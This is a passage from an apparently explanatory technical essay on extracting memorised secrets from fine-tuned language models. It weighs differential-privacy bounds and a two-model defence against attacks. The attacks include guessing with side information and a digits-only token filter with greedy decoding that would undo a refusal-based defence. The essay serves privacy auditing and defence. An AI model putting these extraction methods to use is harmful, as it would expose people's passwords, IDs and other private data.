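| Six digits and a check-digit formula | 16.6 | 0.1% | 0.7% | Yes |
| Six digits, including the first two | 13.3 | 1% | 7.4% | No |
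| A list of 200 numbers that includes the secret | 7.6 | 50% | 93% | No |

The 7.4% is an upper limit, and a real attack may succeed much less often. But no general proof could lower this limit, because Che and colleagues construct a method that reaches it. Their method releases a list of 100 numbers chosen so that the secret is on the list 7.4% of the time, compared with 1% for a random list.

A smaller ε couldn't bring the third row below the 1% limit, because 100 guesses at 10,000 numbers already succeed 1% of the time without the model. Allowing only three login attempts would lower the baseline to 0.03% and the limit at ε = 2 to 0.22%. The company should consider this before release, because outsiders may learn the first two digits years later, when it can no longer retrain a model that people have downloaded.

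Copies weaken the guarantee quickly. If a number appears in k emails and the guarantee protects one email at a time, the condition uses kε in place of ε. With 100 guesses and ε = 2, three copies raise the limit for a random six-digit number from 0.07% to 4%, and five copies raise it to almost 100%. A customer who writes every month would have almost no guaranteed protection. The company can avoid this by using a training method that protects all of a customer's emails as a single record.

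Real training often leaks less than the limit allows. When Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 410M with differential privacy, they extracted none of the planted secrets, even with ε = 16 and eight copies, values at which the formula guarantees almost nothing. The result is encouraging, but it applies only to the attacks they ran.

The min-entropy condition is exact when all candidates are equally likely. For other distributions it may be too strict, because it assigns all m guesses the probability of the most likely one. In a simulation with ε = 1 and four guesses, Che and colleagues used a secret with 2.5 bits of min-entropy. The simplified calculation gives a baseline of 71%, but the true baseline was 35.5%. Their attack recovered the secret 41% of the time, well within the limit of 76%, so an auditor would have been wrong to conclude from that rate that the privacy claim was false. The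 same method extracted a random ten-bit secret 1% of the time.

### Secrets that people choose

Customers who choose their own codes make some values far more common than others. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, give a limit that handles uneven choices directly. If a guess, or a set of guesses, is right with probability κ before the attacker sees the model, then under ε-differential privacy it is right afterwards with probability at most

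e^ε ÷ (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ)

Suppose again that 10% of customers choose the code 1234 and 0.01% choose 7302. At ε = 1, a guess of 1234 can be right at most 23% of the time, and a guess of 7302 at most 0.03%. Both figures are between two and three times the baseline, but customers who chose 1234 face a much higher risk.

For κ = 1% and ε = 2, this formula gives 6.9%, slightly less than the 7.4% in the table, because the two results use different definitions of privacy. Che and colleagues compare a dataset that contains the record with one that doesn't, while Swanberg and colleagues compare two datasets in which one record replaces another. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a method with ε = 2 under the first definition may only have ε = 4 under the second. The company has to check which definition its training software uses before choosing a formula.

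Swanberg and colleagues also calculate the ε needed to protect the most guessable value of three kinds of secret. They measure the attacker's advantage, which is (success rate − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline), and require it to be at most 5%:

| Secret | Largest ε that gives enough protection |
|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 17.8 |
| Name in an Enron email, given the surrounding text | 2.37 |
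| Nine-digit password chosen by a user | 0.25 |

The random number and the password have the same length and alphabet, so the same digits-only filter would fit both, but the password needs an ε about 70 times smaller. A company that tested only random canaries could therefore choose an ε that is much too large for its customers' passwords. The value of 0.25 is less certain because it comes from an assumed distribution of passwords. The published figures imply that about 18% of users share the most popular password.

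The same framework can limit the number of victims. Swanberg and colleagues' bound covers many targets if the secrets are independent, whereas they say an earlier bound by Stock and colleagues (2022), based on a variant called Rényi differential privacy, covers only one target at a time. Suppose 1,000 customers have random numbers, the attacker knows the first two digits of each, and every account allows three guesses. At ε = 2 under the replacement definition, the attacker can expect to get into at most 2.2 accounts, compared with 0.3 by guessing alone. This calculation would not hold if customers in the same household had related numbers.

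To test how close an attack could come to the limit, Swanberg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 100 canaries, each with ten possible secrets. They also calculated how well the best possible attack would do against a simpler system that adds random noise directly to the secrets. This ideal attack almost reached the limit when the secrets were equally likely but fell short when they were not, so the limit may overstate the risk in that case. At ε = 10, the attack on GPT-2 did much worse than the ideal attack, though better attacks may close some of that gap.

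### Whether privacy prevents extraction

Liu and colleagues argue that privacy and resistance to extraction do not imply each other. Their first theorem is that a differentially private model may still be easy to extract text from, and their second is that a model that resists extraction may still reveal whether a record was in its training data.

Both proofs compare two upper limits. The first limits an attacker's advantage in telling which of two records was in the training data:

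(e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1)

The second limits extraction, and is the formula from Swanberg and colleagues with a baseline p₀ in place of κ. At ε = 2 and p₀ = 50%, the limits are 76% and 88%. The extraction limit is the higher of the two whenever

p₀ > (e^ε − 1) ÷ (3e^ε − 1)

which at ε = 2 means a baseline above 30%. Liu and colleagues conclude that in these cases a low risk of the first kind doesn't ensure a low risk of the second. For lower baselines the order reverses, and they draw the opposite conclusion.

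This reasoning doesn't prove either theorem, because an upper limit on a success rate doesn't determine the actual rate. Two rates with limits of 76% and 88% could both be 5%, or the first could be higher than the second. The argument also relies on a formula in which privacy does limit extraction once the baseline is known.

Both theorems are nevertheless true, as two examples show. Suppose a model was trained on no customer data and always outputs "1234" when asked for a customer's code. It is perfectly private, but its output is correct for the 10% of customers who chose that code. Suppose another model correctly reports whether an email was in its training data and reveals nothing else about the email. An attacker learns with certainty whether the email was there but still has only a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the six-digit number in it.

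Che and colleagues produced the second situation in a real language model. They trained Pythia 410M so that at each of four positions, the correct token and three random decoys were about equally likely, giving 4⁴ = 256 possible secrets. A test based on the model's probabilities perfectly distinguished the true secret from unseen text, but an attacker with 16 guesses found the secret in only one of 16 trials, the rate expected by chance.

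Side information could undo this protection by letting the attacker rule out decoys. The following example is calculated from the same design, not taken from the experiments. Suppose the secret contains only digits, and two of the three decoys at each position are letters. A digits-only filter leaves two choices at each of the four positions, or 2⁴ = 16 possible secrets, so the attacker's 16 guesses always include the right one.

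In reply to the first theorem, Che and colleagues show what kind of text an attacker can still extract from a differentially private model. If a method has ε = 2 and an attack succeeds more than 1% of the time, the baseline must be above e^(−2) × 1%, or 0.135%. For an attacker with 100 guesses, that means the text must be one of fewer than about 74,000 equally likely candidates. A differentially private model can therefore leak a common code or a famous sentence, but it can't often leak a long random number that appears once in its training data.

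The reply is sound but doesn't settle the whole dispute. Liu and colleagues count the queries needed to make a model produce a protected text, while Che and colleagues allow unlimited queries and count the final guesses. The reply covers only examples that fit Che and colleagues' approach, and it doesn't address the second theorem.

Liu and colleagues also cite the limited gains from a smaller ε in their GPT-2 experiments, especially for runs of ten tokens, as support for their first theorem. Stock phrases may also explain this result. Many ten-token runs in business emails are stock phrases with a high baseline, and the limit on extraction falls only to the baseline as ε approaches zero. Running the same attack on emails left out of the training data would show how much of the remaining extraction comes from such phrases.

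Their results on membership inference are more directly useful. Some tests for whether a text was in the training data use the probability the model gives it, while others correct for how predictable the text is. Scores from the first kind correlated more closely with extraction risk, because extraction depends on the probability itself. The test that best identified training data was of the second kind, and its scores correlated least with extraction risk. A company that uses such a test to show that its training data is private should therefore still test extraction separately.

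### A defence that combines two models

Differential privacy can make a model less useful, as Noor and colleagues found. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) proposes a different defence for fine-tuned models. The developer splits the training data in two and fine-tunes a separate model on each half. If a secret appears in only one half, only one of the models is fine-tuned on it. The service combines the two models' predictions for each token, so that a token is likely only if both models give it a high probability.

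The simplest way to do this is to take the lower of the two probabilities for each token and rescale the results to sum to one. Segal and colleagues show the weakness of this method with an example in which the only possible tokens are the ten digits. One model has memorised that the next digit is 0, and the other has no preference:

| Next digit | Model that saw the secret | Model that didn't | Combined by lower probability | Combined by lower relative probability |
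|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Each of 1–9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Taking the lower probability cuts the probability of 0 from 0.91 to 0.10 before rescaling. But it also keeps the 0.01 that the model that saw the secret gives every other digit, so after rescaling, 0 is still ten times as likely as any other digit.

Segal and colleagues therefore use relative probabilities, dividing each probability by the geometric mean of the probabilities in its distribution. For the first model, the geometric mean is (0.91 × 0.01⁹)^(1/10), or 0.0157, so the relative probabilities are 58 for the 0 and 0.64 for each other digit. For the second model, they are all 1. Taking the lower value for each digit gives 1 for the 0 and 0.64 for each other digit, which rescale to probabilities of 0.15 and 0.09.

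The full method also uses the base model, which is the model before fine-tuning. For every new token, it works as follows:

1. Convert the predictions of the base model and both fine-tuned models to relative probabilities.
2. For each fine-tuned model, give every token a score equal to its probability times the logarithm of its relative probability divided by the base model's.
3. Keep the ten tokens with the highest scores, and replace the relative probabilities of all the others with the base model's values, apart from a small rescaling.
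4. Take the lower of the two fine-tuned models' values for each token, and rescale to sum to one.

The third step, called smoothing, removes most of the small changes that fine-tuning makes across the vocabulary while keeping those that matter most to the output.

### Results on ten-digit IDs

Segal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on invented names, each paired with a ten-digit ID. They used 3,000 examples in each half and trained for 50 passes over the data to encourage memorisation. The attacker supplied a name, recorded the next digit, added it to the prompt and repeated the process:

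| Method | Average digits recovered | Whole ID recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model, no defence | 7.4 | 73% |
| Lower probability | 2.4 | 15% |
| Lower relative probability | 1.9 | 6% |
| Full method with a fixed set of base probabilities | 1.8 | 5% |
| Full method with the original base model | 0.43 | Under 0.1% |
| One fine-tuned model, IDs it hasn't seen | 0.12 | 1 in 10 billion |

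The full method is a large improvement, but some information still leaks. Guessing digits at random would recover 0.11 digits on average. If every digit had the same chance of being right, an average of 0.43 would mean a chance of about 30% per digit, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The defence had little effect on usefulness. It predicted the next token about as accurately as a single fine-tuned model. In a separate test, smoothing lowered the model's score on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge and reasoning questions, from 45.83% to 45.75%. The service has to run three models for each token, though it can run them in parallel.

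The defence relies on keeping every copy of a secret in the same half of the data. If a customer's number appears in emails in both halves, both models may memorise it and the combined model may return it. Segal and colleagues suggest grouping similar examples together. The energy company could instead assign each customer's emails to one half, but it would also have to look for copies in other people's emails.

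### Why a defence has to reduce ratios

Segal and colleagues report no attack that uses a token filter or a restricted alphabet. The calculations below, derived from the filtering formula and their algorithm, are not in their paper.

A filter rescales all allowed tokens equally, so the ratios between them don't change. The filtered probability of the correct token is

1 ÷ (1 + the sum, over all other allowed tokens, of P(other) / P(correct))

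If an attacker bans every token except digits, the chance of sampling each digit depends only on the ratios between the digits' original probabilities. A defence that makes all digits less likely by the same factor therefore has no effect on this attacker.

Suppose a model gives each correct digit of a six-digit number a probability of 0.91 and each wrong digit 0.01. The company trains it to refuse 99% of the time at every position, which lowers these probabilities to 0.0091 and 0.0001. Without a filter, the chance of getting all six digits falls from 57% to less than 1 in a trillion. A digits-only filter removes the refusal and restores the 57% chance.

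Lowering the ratio between the correct digit and each wrong one gives real protection:

| Ratio of correct digit to each wrong digit | Filtered chance per digit | Filtered chance of all six |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | 0.91 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 2.1% |
| 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0001% |

The first three rows use the ratios from the digit example for the model that saw the secret, the combination by lower probability, and the combination by lower relative probability. Relative probabilities appear to solve most of the problem, but that example has a vocabulary of only ten tokens.

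With a realistic vocabulary, the advantage can disappear. Suppose there are 32,000 tokens, the digits have the same probabilities as before, and both models give every other token the same tiny probability. The geometric mean now depends almost entirely on the other 31,990 tokens, so it is nearly the same for both models. Using relative probabilities then makes almost no difference, and the correct digit is again ten times as likely as each wrong one.

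The formal guarantee doesn't reveal this problem. Segal and colleagues prove that a token's relative probability in the combined model is at most e^k times its value in either fine-tuned model, and they report k for each prompt. In the 32,000-token example, k is below 0.001, which suggests strong protection. But k limits only how much a token's relative probability can rise. The correct digit hardly rises compared with the rest of the vocabulary, while the wrong digits fall to a tenth of their values in the model that didn't see the secret. A digits-only filter removes the rest of the vocabulary, which leaves a ratio of ten between the correct digit and the wrong ones.

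Smoothing can correct this. Suppose the base model also gives each digit a probability of 0.10. In the model trained on the secret, the correct digit has a high score, so the method keeps it. The wrong digits have negative scores because they are less likely than in the base model, so the method replaces them with the base model's values. After the final step, all ten digits are equally likely, so a filter reveals nothing.

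This only works if the base model expects digits. If it gives digits almost no probability, all ten have positive scores, the method keeps them all, and the ratio returns to ten. This is consistent with the results on IDs, where the original base model protected much better than a fixed set of probabilities. Segal and colleagues give a similar explanation, saying that the method fails to smooth digits because the fixed probabilities for them are too low.

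Even a small ratio can be dangerous if the attacker controls the temperature. When the correct digit is 1.6 times as likely as each wrong one, it ranks first, so greedy decoding with a digits-only filter returns it every time. A service that uses this defence should therefore also fix the temperature, although an attacker who can see token probabilities could still pick the most likely digit.

A filter alone might not have changed the ID results much. The undefended model recovered 0.12 digits of unseen IDs on average, close to the 0.11 expected from random digits. This suggests that the model already gave nearly all its probability to digits after the prompt, leaving little for a filter to remove. The published figures don't show whether the same is true of the combined model. An evaluator could check by measuring how much probability it gives to allowed tokens at each position, then running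 a filtered greedy attack on the trained IDs and on IDs that were in neither half of the data.
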